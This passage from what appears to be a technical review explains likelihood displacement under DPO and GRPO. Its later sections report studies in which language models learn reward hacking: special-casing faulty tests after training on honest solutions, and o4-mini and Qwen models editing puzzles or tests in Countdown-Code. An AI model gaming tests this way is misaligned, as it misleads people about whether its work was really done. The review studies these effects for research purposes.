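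The tokens that gain most lie far along the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which can be very different from $W_{y^+}$, so they may not be close to the chosen token. When the two answers are similar, most of what they have in common cancels in the subtraction, leaving what distinguishes them. For "No" and "Never", that may be mainly the strength of the refusal. Razin and colleagues report that the difference often has a large component at right angles to the chosen token's unembedding. Earlier research found that directions among unembeddings often correspond to meanings, so a token far along the difference can mean something unrelated to the chosen token or even the opposite. If the rejected answer had been "Yes", the direction would have pointed from agreement to refusal, and the tokens that gained would probably have been other ways to refuse.

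For longer answers the rule is much less informative. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how the probability of any other answer changes, but it contains coefficients that can be positive or negative, and they say it is hard to know which is typical. But the extra terms in the formula generally raise the probability of answers that start with the same words as the chosen one, and lower it for answers that start with the same words as the rejected one. So a model trained to prefer one refusal to another might shift towards variants of the preferred refusal, which would be harmless, or towards something that begins quite differently.

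Other training pairs can also take probability from a chosen answer. This is unsurprising if the pairs conflict, as when "No" is the chosen answer to one prompt and the rejected answer to another. But it can also happen without any conflict. Suppose "No" is the chosen answer to prompt A, and a second pair teaches the model to prefer "Sure" to "Maybe" on prompt B. For one-token answers in the simplified model, the second pair changes the log-probability of "No" on prompt A in proportion to

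$$\big(\pi(\text{Maybe} \mid A) - \pi(\text{Sure} \mid A)\big)\,\langle h_A, h_B\rangle$$

In the prompts that Razin and colleagues examined, the inner product of the hidden embeddings was almost always positive. If the model gives "Maybe" a probability of 0.05 on prompt A and "Sure" 0.15, the difference is −0.10, so the second pair makes "No" less likely on A. It also makes "Sure" more likely there. This resembles the carry-over between questions that Ren and Sutherland proposed for imitation.

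Whether displacement does harm also depends on how many good answers could gain the lost probability. A request for a poem has many good answers, so a fall in the probability of the chosen one may do no harm. A maths problem has few correct answers, and most alternatives are wrong. Razin and colleagues conclude that almost any displacement is catastrophic in such cases, and suggest that the drop in maths and reasoning scores that several groups observed after DPO is an example. One could object that a correct solution can be worded in many ways, so some displacement between correct solutions should be harmless.

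### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland have another explanation of where the probability goes, which doesn't depend on the meanings of tokens. They argue that a negative gradient moves probability mainly to the output that was already most likely, and they call this the squeezing effect.

Under the softmax function, a negative gradient that makes token $y$ less likely lowers $y$'s score and raises the scores of all the other tokens, since both changes reduce $y$'s share of the total. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, derives that each alternative's score rises in proportion to its current probability. The most likely alternative therefore gets the largest increase.

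Suppose three options A, B and C have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a negative-gradient step of size 1 penalizes C. A's score rises by 0.7, B's rises by 0.2, and C's falls by 0.9. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its change gives

$$0.7\,e^{0.7} \approx 1.410, \qquad 0.2\,e^{0.2} \approx 0.244, \qquad 0.1\,e^{-0.9} \approx 0.041$$

These add up to about 1.695, and dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of roughly 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. B lost more than a quarter of its probability, even though it wasn't penalized and its score rose, because A's score rose much more. If B was a good answer and A was a bland or wrong one, the penalty on C made the model worse.

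The outcome is quite different if the penalized option is the most likely one. A step of the same size against A changes the probabilities to 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13, so both alternatives gain. There is a simple rule for small steps. If the penalized token has probability $p_y$, another token gains only if its own probability is above

$$\sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

When C is penalized, this threshold is 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.44, so A gains and B loses. When A is penalized, the threshold is 0.54 − 0.7 = −0.16, so every alternative gains. The rule explains why, as Ren describes in his thesis, squeezing gets worse when the model is already confident (because the sum of squares is then large) and when the penalized answer is already unlikely.

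Both conditions are common in DPO. Models that have been through imitation training often put most of their probability on one next word. Off-policy rejected answers are often unlikely from the start, and DPO makes them even less likely as training goes on. Ren suggests that on-policy data often works better partly because training then penalizes answers the model was fairly likely to give, and the lost probability spreads more widely.

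*Gradient-Gated DPO* points out that squeezing also appears in multiclass logistic regression, a simple statistical model with a softmax output and no neural network, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to language.

### Does squeezing explain displacement under DPO?

The calculation above contains only a penalty, whereas DPO always combines a penalty on one answer with a push in favour of another. Razin and colleagues object that this difference is decisive, because in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, with one-token answers and a frozen hidden embedding, DPO can never lower the probability of the chosen answer.

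The same three options show why. Let B be the chosen answer and C the rejected one. The penalty on C changes the scores of A, B and C by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9. The push in favour of B changes them by −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1. The total is 0, +1 and −1, so A's increase has disappeared:

| Option | Start | Penalize C only | Favour B and penalize C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
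| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The penalty alone lowers B from 0.20 to 0.14. With both pushes, B rises to 0.42, and even the most likely option loses probability.

Ren accepts this calculation but replies that it applies to only a small part of a real answer, because the two pushes cancel only when they act in the same context. Suppose the chosen answer begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe". The words "think" and "don't" both follow "I", so the squeezing cancels there. After that, the contexts differ, and the model predicts the chosen answer's next word from "I think" and the rejected answer's from "I don't". The penalty on "believe" squeezes probability towards the most likely word after "I don't", and training on the chosen answer provides no opposing push in that context.

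This reply leaves a gap, since squeezing after "I don't" can affect a chosen answer that begins "I think" only if the change carries over to that answer's own contexts. Ren recognizes this and expects the amount that carries over to depend on how similarly the model treats the contexts. His explanation therefore also relies on similarity, much as Razin and colleagues' does.

Once changes carry over between contexts, the pushes from chosen and rejected answers often won't cancel on average, because one can be much stronger than the other. If the model already gives a chosen word probability 0.95, the push in favour of it raises its score by only 0.05 and lowers all the others by 0.05 in total. If a rejected word has probability 0.001 and the most likely alternative has 0.9, the penalty on the rejected word raises that alternative's score by 0.9. After imitation training, many pairs of positions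 will combine a weak push from the chosen answer with a strong one from the rejected answer.

Ren also argues that the pushes build up differently over a dataset: "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." Many words can reasonably continue a text, and the chosen answers in a dataset contain many of them, so the pushes in their favour are spread out. Penalties on different rejected words all raise whichever word is currently the most likely. Each penalty may have a tiny effect on a given chosen answer, but a dataset contains thousands of them. Ren supports this with a small simulation, but he hasn't proved that the accumulated squeezing outweighs the accumulated pushes in favour of chosen answers. Whether it does depends on how much carries over and on the relative strength of the pushes, both of which vary between datasets.

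Squeezing makes a chosen word more likely if it is already the most likely word in its context. Only the other chosen words lose probability, and a long answer usually contains some of them.

The two explanations differ on which texts gain probability. According to Ren, the probability should collect on the most likely token at each position. Those tokens needn't form a grammatical sentence, because the model picks each one to follow the dataset's words, not the other picks. He connects this concentration of probability to a familiar failure in which models keep repeating the same simple phrases. According to Razin and colleagues, even an initially unlikely token can gain a lot of probability, provided its unembedding lies in the right direction.

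The "No" and "Never" example distinguishes the two effects. "No" was the most likely token at the start, so squeezing from the penalty on "Never" should have made "No" more likely and "Yes", with a probability of 0.09, less likely. Instead, "Yes" gained nearly all of the lost probability because of where its unembedding lay. Squeezing can't explain a reversal of meaning like this, and the direction of the unembeddings gives no particular reason to expect repetitive text. Both effects can occur in the same training run, and a fall in the chosen answer's log-probability is compatible with either.

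## Controlled tests of the explanations

An ordinary DPO run combines every suspected cause of displacement: thousands of pairs, long answers, shared wording and an earlier round of imitation. Several groups have run smaller experiments that remove or vary these causes one at a time.

### One prompt and one-token answers

Researchers have blamed likelihood displacement on limited model capacity, interference between many training pairs, long answers in which many tokens affect each other, and the imitation training that usually comes before DPO. To test whether any of these is necessary, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers.

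The prompts come from Persona, a dataset of statements that the model has to agree or disagree with. The researchers first fine-tuned each model for one pass over the data, with the chosen tokens as labels. They then picked one prompt at random and trained on it with DPO, and did this ten times for each pair of answers. The table gives the chosen token's average probability before DPO and at its lowest point during DPO, along with some of the tokens that gained:

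| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
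| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

(The other forms differ in capitalization or in a leading space, which makes them separate tokens.)

The experiment shows that none of the four proposed causes is necessary for displacement. It occurred with only one training pair, one-token answers, and a model whose eight billion parameters gave it ample capacity to learn a one-word answer to one question. Results were similar for models that skipped the imitation phase and for models trained with IPO, another margin loss. Any of the four could still make displacement worse, and earlier work had found that adding training pairs does.

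As in the invented "No" and "Never" example, squeezing can't easily explain these results, because the chosen token was initially the most likely in all six rows. A shift in the hidden embedding can explain both the fall and the gain for "Yes".

The biggest fall in the table, Llama-3-8B's on "Yes", may be the least harmful. The model nearly stopped giving that answer, but the answers that became notably more likely were other ways of writing the same word, so a user would hardly notice the change. OLMo-1B's fall on "No" was slightly smaller but much more harmful.

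This setting is extreme because DPO trained repeatedly on one prompt, with no other pairs to limit how the model changed. The experiment provides strong evidence about what can cause displacement but little about how often each cause matters in a normal run.

### Shared words after the label

Yuan and colleagues tested the shared-word explanation on the sentiment task described earlier, in which GPT-2 small labels short statements as positive or negative. If words that follow the label drag the chosen answer down, the chosen answer should rise when there are no such words and fall further the more of them there are. The researchers kept the task the same and changed only the format of the answers:

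| Chosen answer (the rejected one has the opposite label) | Shared words after the label | Chosen log-probability under DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Positive" | 0 | Rose |
| "Positive sentiment" | 1 | Fell |
| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" | 5 | Fell further |

The gradients followed the same pattern. With one-token answers, the cosine similarity between the two answers' gradients soon became negative and stayed negative. When the answers shared an ending, the similarity was positive, and it was higher for the longer ending. A fourth format, which also put "It has a" before the label, let the researchers compare individual tokens. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

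This is good evidence for the shared-word explanation, because the statements and labels were the same in every format. But the longer format adds length as well as shared words. A test with a long ending worded differently in the two answers would separate these effects. In both formats where the chosen answer's probability fell, the measured gradients met the condition for it to rise, so the word-by-word argument predicted the direction better than the whole-answer gradient formula did.

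The probability of the chosen one-token answer rose in this experiment but fell in the Persona experiment, even when "Yes" was preferred to "No", a pair as opposite in meaning as "Positive" and "Negative". Different starting probabilities may explain this. If a model divides nearly all its probability between two labels, any probability the rejected label loses goes at first to the chosen one, because every other token has very little. In the Persona runs, the chosen token mostly started above 0.9, so the rejected token had little probability to lose, and other forms of the chosen word may have held much of the remainder. Neither paper tests this explanation.

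### Ranking real pairs by similarity

Both experiments use answers that no real dataset would contain. To test whether similarity matters in realistic data, Razin and colleagues computed the CHES score of every pair in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They then selected five subsets of 512 pairs each, with the lowest scores, the highest scores, and scores around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model with DPO on each subset and measured how the log-probability of that subset's chosen answers changed. If the theory is right, this log-probability should rise less or fall more in subsets with higher scores.

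They repeated the procedure with two simpler measures of similarity: edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a cause of displacement, and the inner product of the two answers' last hidden embeddings.

On UltraFeedback, the CHES ranking matched the outcomes perfectly in every model. Subsets with high scores had severe displacement, while the chosen answers became more likely in subsets with low scores. Edit distance and last embedding did not predict the outcome. In almost all the subsets selected by these measures, the chosen answers gained probability on average, and the few falls were small. The researchers report similar findings on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

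So edit distance is a poor guide to which pairs cause displacement in these datasets. This doesn't refute Pal and colleagues' original observation, which concerned pairs that differ by only a few changes. Answers to open-ended requests are seldom that close, so even the subset with the lowest edit distance may have contained few such pairs. In the sentiment experiment, where the answers differed by exactly one word, the chosen answer did become less likely. Near-identical wording is probably one way for answers to look alike to a model, with other kinds of similarity mattering more in ordinary preference data.

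The CHES result has a separate problem because the score depends on response length. The rejected answer was often longer in pairs with high scores, and the chosen answer was often longer in pairs with low scores. Length could also cause displacement directly, because longer rejected answers tend to have larger gradients. The outcome measure, a change in log-probability, depends on length too. The researchers ran two comparisons, both based on similarity, and neither ranked the pairs by difference in length. It's therefore unclear how much of the CHES score's success comes from the content of the embeddings. When they later used the score to filter refusal data, they switched to a length-normalized version because of this dependence on length.

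Despite that doubt, the experiment is more informative than a correlation within one training run, because a separate copy of the model was trained on each subset. Pairs from one subset therefore couldn't affect the results for another.

### Accumulated squeezing in a toy model

Ren's claim that squeezing builds up over a dataset needs a different kind of test because, according to the calculation for a single context, the pushes from the two answers should cancel. He used a model that predicts each token from the previous one, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. Each token has a fixed random vector in place of a hidden embedding, and training changes only the last layer. The chosen and rejected sequences are equally long and consist of tokens drawn uniformly at random.

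When Ren trained the model on the chosen sequences alone, its predictions became flatter, but adding equally strong penalties on the rejected sequences made them much more peaked. If the rewards and penalties had cancelled out, the predictions should have stayed roughly the same. Ren concludes that squeezing accumulates over long sequences even when training pairs each penalty with an equal reward.

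There is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. Take one context, and let $p$ be the model's predictions there. A chosen token $a$ pushes the scores by $e_a - p$, and a rejected token $b$ pushes them by $-(e_b - p)$. Since both tokens come from the uniform distribution $u$, the average pushes are

$$\text{chosen only: } u - p, \qquad\qquad \text{chosen and rejected: } (u - p) - (u - p) = 0$$

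Training on chosen sequences only always pushes the model back towards uniform predictions, so the flattening is imitation working correctly on random data. On average, the penalties cancel this push. Chance differences between the chosen and rejected tokens can then accumulate, and as the scores drift at random, the predictions become more peaked. Squeezing may well add to this in contexts that happen to occur more often in rejected sequences. But the simulation can't separate the effects of random drift and squeezing, and a version in which the chosen sequences follow some pattern would be a better test.

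There is evidence from a real model that displacement accumulates steadily. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* tracked chosen answers over four passes through the training data. Of those that lost probability in the first pass under DPO, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three, which is too regular to be random drift. Under the paper's own loss, SquaredPO, which pulls an answer back more strongly the further it falls, the figure was 4.21%. The persistence therefore depends on the loss as well as on the pairs. It fits squeezing and the similarity explanation equally well, because training on the same pairs pushes probabilities in much the same way in every pass.

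### Training on groups of the model's own answers

Ren also suggested that on-policy data should reduce squeezing, because training then penalizes answers that the model was fairly likely to give. Reinforcement learning tests whether this is enough, since it trains a model on its own answers by raising the probability of those that score well.

A widely used method of this kind is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then converts the reward into an advantage by comparing it with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

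$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of every token in the others, in proportion to $A_i$. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The upward and downward weights each total about 3.46, so for a single question GRPO resembles DPO with several chosen and rejected answers. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, there is no update.

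Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for displacement under GRPO. They define "lazy likelihood displacement" as a case where, for a correct answer $y^+$ and a small number $\epsilon \ge 0$,

$$\log \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

When $\epsilon = 0$, the correct answer has to lose probability, as in ordinary displacement. A positive $\epsilon$ also includes correct answers that gain very little probability.

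One experiment used three small models and maths questions for which the model wrote both right and wrong answers. For each question, the researchers started from the same parameters, made a single GRPO update, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers. They then repeated the update without the wrong answers by setting every negative advantage to zero. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, normal GRPO made the correct answers to a significant portion of the questions less likely. In two Qwen models, it barely raised the log-probability of the correct answers to many questions. Without the wrong answers, the gains were much larger, and several times as large for many of the questions where normal GRPO had helped least.

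On-policy data therefore doesn't remove the problem, partly because it makes right and wrong answers more alike. A model that gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next will often write much the same solution both times, and GRPO penalizes the correct steps in the wrong attempt as heavily as the mistake. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were almost right, or that reached the right result but in the wrong format.

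Deng and colleagues checked this more systematically and found support for it. They computed a similarity score for each question from the hidden embeddings of its right and wrong answers. Among 57 questions for the DeepSeek model, the ten with the highest scores included five of the ten with the smallest gains, compared with fewer than two expected by chance. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the overlap was six out of ten, compared with about two by chance.

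For some questions, though, the correct answers gained less probability in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without the penalties. In a full training run on that model, average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 19.10% to 41.14% with normal GRPO and to 39.84% without the wrong answers. Removing the penalties generally made the recorded correct answers gain more probability in the one-update test, but it didn't make the trained model more accurate. The accuracy gap is small, and about half of it comes from one extra problem solved on a 30-problem test.

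### Sparing the correct steps in wrong answers

If shared steps are the cause, a penalty that spares them should help more than one that is weaker everywhere. Deng and colleagues score each token $k'$ of a wrong answer by

$$s_{k'} = \sum_i \sum_k \alpha_{k,k'} \langle h^+_{i,k}, h^-_{k'} \rangle$$

where $i$ runs over the correct answers and $k$ over their tokens. Unlike the CHES score, this keeps the coefficients $\alpha$, and with them the information about which words come next. A high score means that penalizing the token would do a lot of harm to the correct answers. Their method, called negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty on tokens whose score passes a threshold.

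In one example, the question is how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. The wrong answer lists the primes correctly, then omits 29 and gives a count of eight instead of nine. The high-scoring tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the valid part of the reasoning.

In the one-update test, removing the penalty from the high-scoring tokens improved the change in the correct answers' log-probability on every question. Removing it from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly. This control makes the experiment one of the better tests of the similarity explanation, because the two conditions differ only in which tokens are exempt from the penalty.

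The effect on accuracy is less clear. These are the averages over the five maths tests after full training:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.88 | 36.30 |

NTHR did better in all five comparisons, but some of the tests are very small. The 3B model's whole net gain comes from one of these small tests, where its score rose from 35.0 to 47.5, and its results on the other four roughly cancel out. The method is also sensitive to how much it reduces the penalty. The researchers tried three settings on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and one scored 40.60, below ordinary GRPO. Weakening the penalty on every token of the wrong answers gave 40.00, so it seems to matter which tokens get the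 weaker penalty.

These models have at most three billion parameters, but trouble with penalties also occurs in much larger ones. Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, points to Kimina-Prover, a 72-billion-parameter model that writes formal proofs. Its output format broke down early in GRPO training, and its developers responded by randomly discarding some of the penalized answers. Yang suggests that small groups are part of the cause. If there are 255 equally likely wrong answers and a group contains seven of them, the update pushes those seven down about 32 times as hard as it would if it covered all 255, which also makes similar correct answers less likely. This would make individual updates erratic, but different groups contain different wrong answers, so it doesn't by itself explain a steady decline.

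### Collapse in search agents

Such a decline does occur when models learn to use a search engine. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by writing search queries, reading the results and replying. Under ordinary GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, and their reward dropped to zero.

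The log-probability of correct answers changed in three phases. At first it stayed flat while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120 it declined slowly, though the reward kept rising. After that it fell sharply, the gradients grew rapidly, and training broke down. The slow decline was not necessarily harmful, since a model can spread its probability over a wider range of correct answers. The researchers also ran the one-update test on the 3B instruction-tuned model at different stages of training. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the log-probability of the correct answers for more than half of the questions tested.

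Shared steps again seem to be an important cause. As the model learns to search, more of its wrong answers begin with a good query and go wrong later. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong answers retrieved the same documents as the first search in a correct one. GRPO still penalizes those queries. The log-probability of the first query fell faster than that of the text after the search results, which is consistent with the penalty on good queries driving the decline. The search results add a second problem, because the model didn't write them and assigns lower probability to what it writes after them. Unlikely tokens in wrong answers then produce large penalties, which make later answers even less likely.

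The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a term to the loss that resists falls in log-probability. It applies to answers that GRPO isn't penalizing. It switches on only when the total log-probability of a query or reply has dropped since the previous version of the model, and it acts only on the tokens that dropped. With it, none of the four models collapsed. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering tests, and for GRPO it uses the best version from before the collapse:

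| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruction-tuned | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned | 0.396 | 0.483 |

For the 3B base model, which tended to search only once, a variant with weaker protection for the final reply reached 0.440.

These gains are much larger than those from NTHR, probably because the comparison run had to stop early. LLDS prevents the collapse, which is fairly strong evidence that falling log-probabilities contribute to it. With a weight of 0.01 on the extra term, the collapse came at around step 220 instead of 200, and with a weight of 0.2 it didn't happen. However, a term that resists falls in probability also limits how far each update can move the model, and a general limit of similar strength might have prevented the collapse as well. Comparing LLDS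 with such a limit would show whether protecting the correct answers is what prevents the collapse.

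## Suppressing harmful outputs with good examples

Researchers need copies of the same model from before and after each stage of training to measure how much imitation reduces the rate of bad outputs, but few companies release these copies.

### Advice that stops at sympathy

The Allen Institute for AI does release them for its OLMo-2 models. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) tested three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, the model after imitation training, and the model after both imitation training and DPO. Ariel and Laban wrote 230 requests for advice and gave them to each version.

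Raters looked for answers that offer comfort instead of the help somebody asked for. This failure is called goal displacement, a term from the sociology of organizations that is unrelated to likelihood displacement. To score an answer, a rater mentally deletes every sentence that only sympathizes or reassures. The answer fails if what remains is noticeably thin.

The requests differ in whether the person is upset and whether some fact makes the obvious answer wrong. In one, for example, a 62-year-old wants to become an airline pilot, although American airline pilots have to retire at 65. If the person is upset and no such fact applies, they want sympathy, so the scoring is reversed and unrequested problem-solving counts as the failure.

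| Request (number) | Failure | Base | After imitation | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upset, with a constraint (65) | Comfort without practical help | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Constraint only (65) | Encouragement that ignores the constraint | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Upset only (35) | Unrequested problem-solving | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| Neither (65) | Encouragement instead of an answer | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0% |

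For people who were upset and also had a practical problem, imitation left the failure rate unchanged, while DPO cut it by almost three quarters. Imitation did change individual answers. Ariel and Laban's significance test compares the two versions request by request, and its p-value of 0.85 implies that about 14 requests went from failure to success and about 14 from success to failure. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, because the model samples its answers.

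Part of the reason may be that good and bad answers to these requests often begin alike. In one of the benchmark's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a frightened, uninsured person with type 1 diabetes by acknowledging the fear and then listing cheap insulin and assistance programmes. Llama 3 8B offered only sympathy and suggestions for self-care to somebody with an unfaithful wife, children, a mortgage and a trip the following week. Training a model to imitate answers like Claude's also makes the sympathetic opening more likely, and a bad answer can consist of little else. Ariel and Laban didn't test this explanation.

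The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of negative examples, because the DPO stage trained the model on additional data. A better control would have continued imitation training on the chosen answers from the DPO pairs. Ariel and Laban therefore say only that the improvement is associated with preference training. In the code-completion experiments described earlier, imitation alone did as well as a loss that penalizes bad answers, so penalizing them doesn't always help.

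Imitation accounts for the whole improvement on requests from people who only wanted to be heard, a 60-point drop in the failure rate. The drop is less impressive than it looks because a base model often continues a text instead of replying to it, and the judges counted such output as a failure. Good examples are effective at teaching a model to hold a conversation. DPO didn't reduce failures further; they went from 11 to 12 out of 35.

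Two language models did the scoring, so Ariel and Laban checked 25 answers from each version themselves. By their averaged scores, the base model failed on six, the imitation-trained model on eight and the DPO model on one. The sample deliberately included many suspected failures, so these counts don't estimate the real failure rates, but they follow the same pattern as the language models' scores.

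### Cheating learned from honest solutions

Imitation can also increase a bad behaviour even when every example ends well. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) demonstrates this with reward hacking (earning credit for a task without really doing it).

Their tasks were small programming problems. Each came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing the wrong one. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and it cheated in 28% of its solutions. They then sampled ten solutions per problem and kept one honest solution for each problem that had any. A language model did the initial sorting, and Azarbal removed two or three cheats that it had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.

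The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on those solutions in two ways. When they kept the encouragement to cheat in the training prompts, the model cheated less on new problems of the same kind. When they deleted the encouragement, the model cheated significantly more than before training, even though it had never been trained on a cheating solution.

The solutions included the model's reasoning as well as its code, and the model learned to imitate both. The model mentions the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, states an intention to pass them in 32%, and recognizes that one of them is wrong in 20%. In one example, where the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, the model notes that the tests look wrong and considers adding conditions to satisfy them, but its code just returns the minimum. With the encouragement deleted, this example teaches the model to think about satisfying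 faulty tests when nobody has asked it to.

Here is how that could raise the rate of cheating, with invented numbers:

| | Reasoning that focuses on the tests | Cheats after such reasoning | Cheats otherwise | Cheats overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A before training | 5% | 60% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Model B before training | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Either model after training | 32% | 40% | 8% | 18.2% |

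Training on honest solutions makes cheating less likely after either kind of reasoning. But model A's reasoning now focuses on the tests much more often, which outweighs this improvement, so the model cheats more overall. Model B's reasoning already focused on the tests more often than the training examples did, so its cheating falls. The arithmetic is the same as for "It is 13" in the earlier example.

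The results for other models are consistent with this. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, without the encouragement, increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often before training. Every model cheated more after training without the encouragement than after training with it.

The misbehaviour may also spread through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that a copy of it wrote, even when the text has no visible connection to the trait. Subliminal learning usually works best between copies of the same model, so the effect on other models suggests that the visible reasoning is at least partly responsible. However, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the examples. Azarbal later commented that both the reasoning and subliminal learning probably contribute, and that in another researcher's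 experiments, stricter filters on the reasoning reduced misbehaviour but did not eliminate it.

One reader of the post objected that discarding completions that cheat might leave mostly problems on which cheating is unnatural. On such problems, talking about cheating may be the closest a model comes to doing it, so the filtered data would still favour cheating. Azarbal replied that taking the best of ten samples had kept many problems on which the model often cheated. Another reader asked whether all the reasoning was as suspicious as the published excerpts. Azarbal classed two of ten randomly sampled passages as suspicious, one as borderline and seven as innocent.

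Nobody trained a model on the code alone, without the reasoning, and this is the most important gap. If cheating still rose after that training, the reasoning couldn't be the whole explanation. Azarbal agreed that the experiment would be valuable, and predicted that a milder change, halving the share of passages that mention tests, would shrink the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models.

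In the post, training on honest solutions without the encouragement produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on cheats. This comparison is also less striking than it sounds, because the ordinary training kept the encouragement in its prompts. The model could therefore learn to limit its cheating to prompts that encouraged it.

Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat, and they confirmed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it. Still, one clear case is enough to refute the idea that correct final answers make a set of demonstrations safe.

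Reversing this method also seems to help. A 2026 follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompts had permitted it. This reduced several kinds of misbehaviour, including special-casing and sycophancy. What a model learns from an example therefore depends on how the behaviour compares with what the prompt permits or encourages. In preliminary work, Anthropic used no demonstrations and instead trained models on invented documents that describe Claude as reward hacking either often or never. It found that these descriptions can also change how much a model cheats.

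### Cheating examples that slip through

Real training sets are rarely as clean as those 146 solutions. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a few cheating answers pass an automatic check and end up in the training data.

Their task comes from the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test. It can pass by solving the puzzle, or cheat by changing the puzzle or the test. The arithmetic is easy to check independently, so the researchers could measure cheating exactly.

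The researchers had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write about 16,000 answers and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, though nobody had asked it to. The researchers trained open models to imitate all 15,599 answers, then continued training them with GRPO, which rewarded them for passing the test.

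After imitation training, the models almost never cheated, but several learned to exploit the test within 100 steps of GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems under greedy decoding and 85.0% under ordinary sampling. When the researchers removed the cheats before imitation training and changed nothing else, the same model hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the highest rate of any version they tried.

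So a test of the model straight after imitation would have found almost nothing wrong. But outputs too rare to appear in a test can matter a lot in later training. Suppose each GRPO step uses 32 problems with eight answers to each, or 256 answers in all. If the model cheats once in a million answers, a cheat turns up about once every 3,900 steps, which is longer than the whole run. If imitation raises the rate to one in a thousand, a cheat turns up about every four steps, and GRPO can start rewarding it. An evaluation with a few hundred answers would probably find no cheating in either model.

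Contamination isn't always necessary or sufficient for a model to learn to cheat. Two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat during GRPO without any imitation training. Llama-3.1-8B didn't learn to cheat even after imitating the contaminated set, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The amount of contamination also matters. In separate experiments with 2,000 training examples, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% cheating when 5% of the examples were cheats, and at roughly 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% were. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in all three cases, so it probably stayed below 20% after the 1.2% set because that set contained so few cheats.

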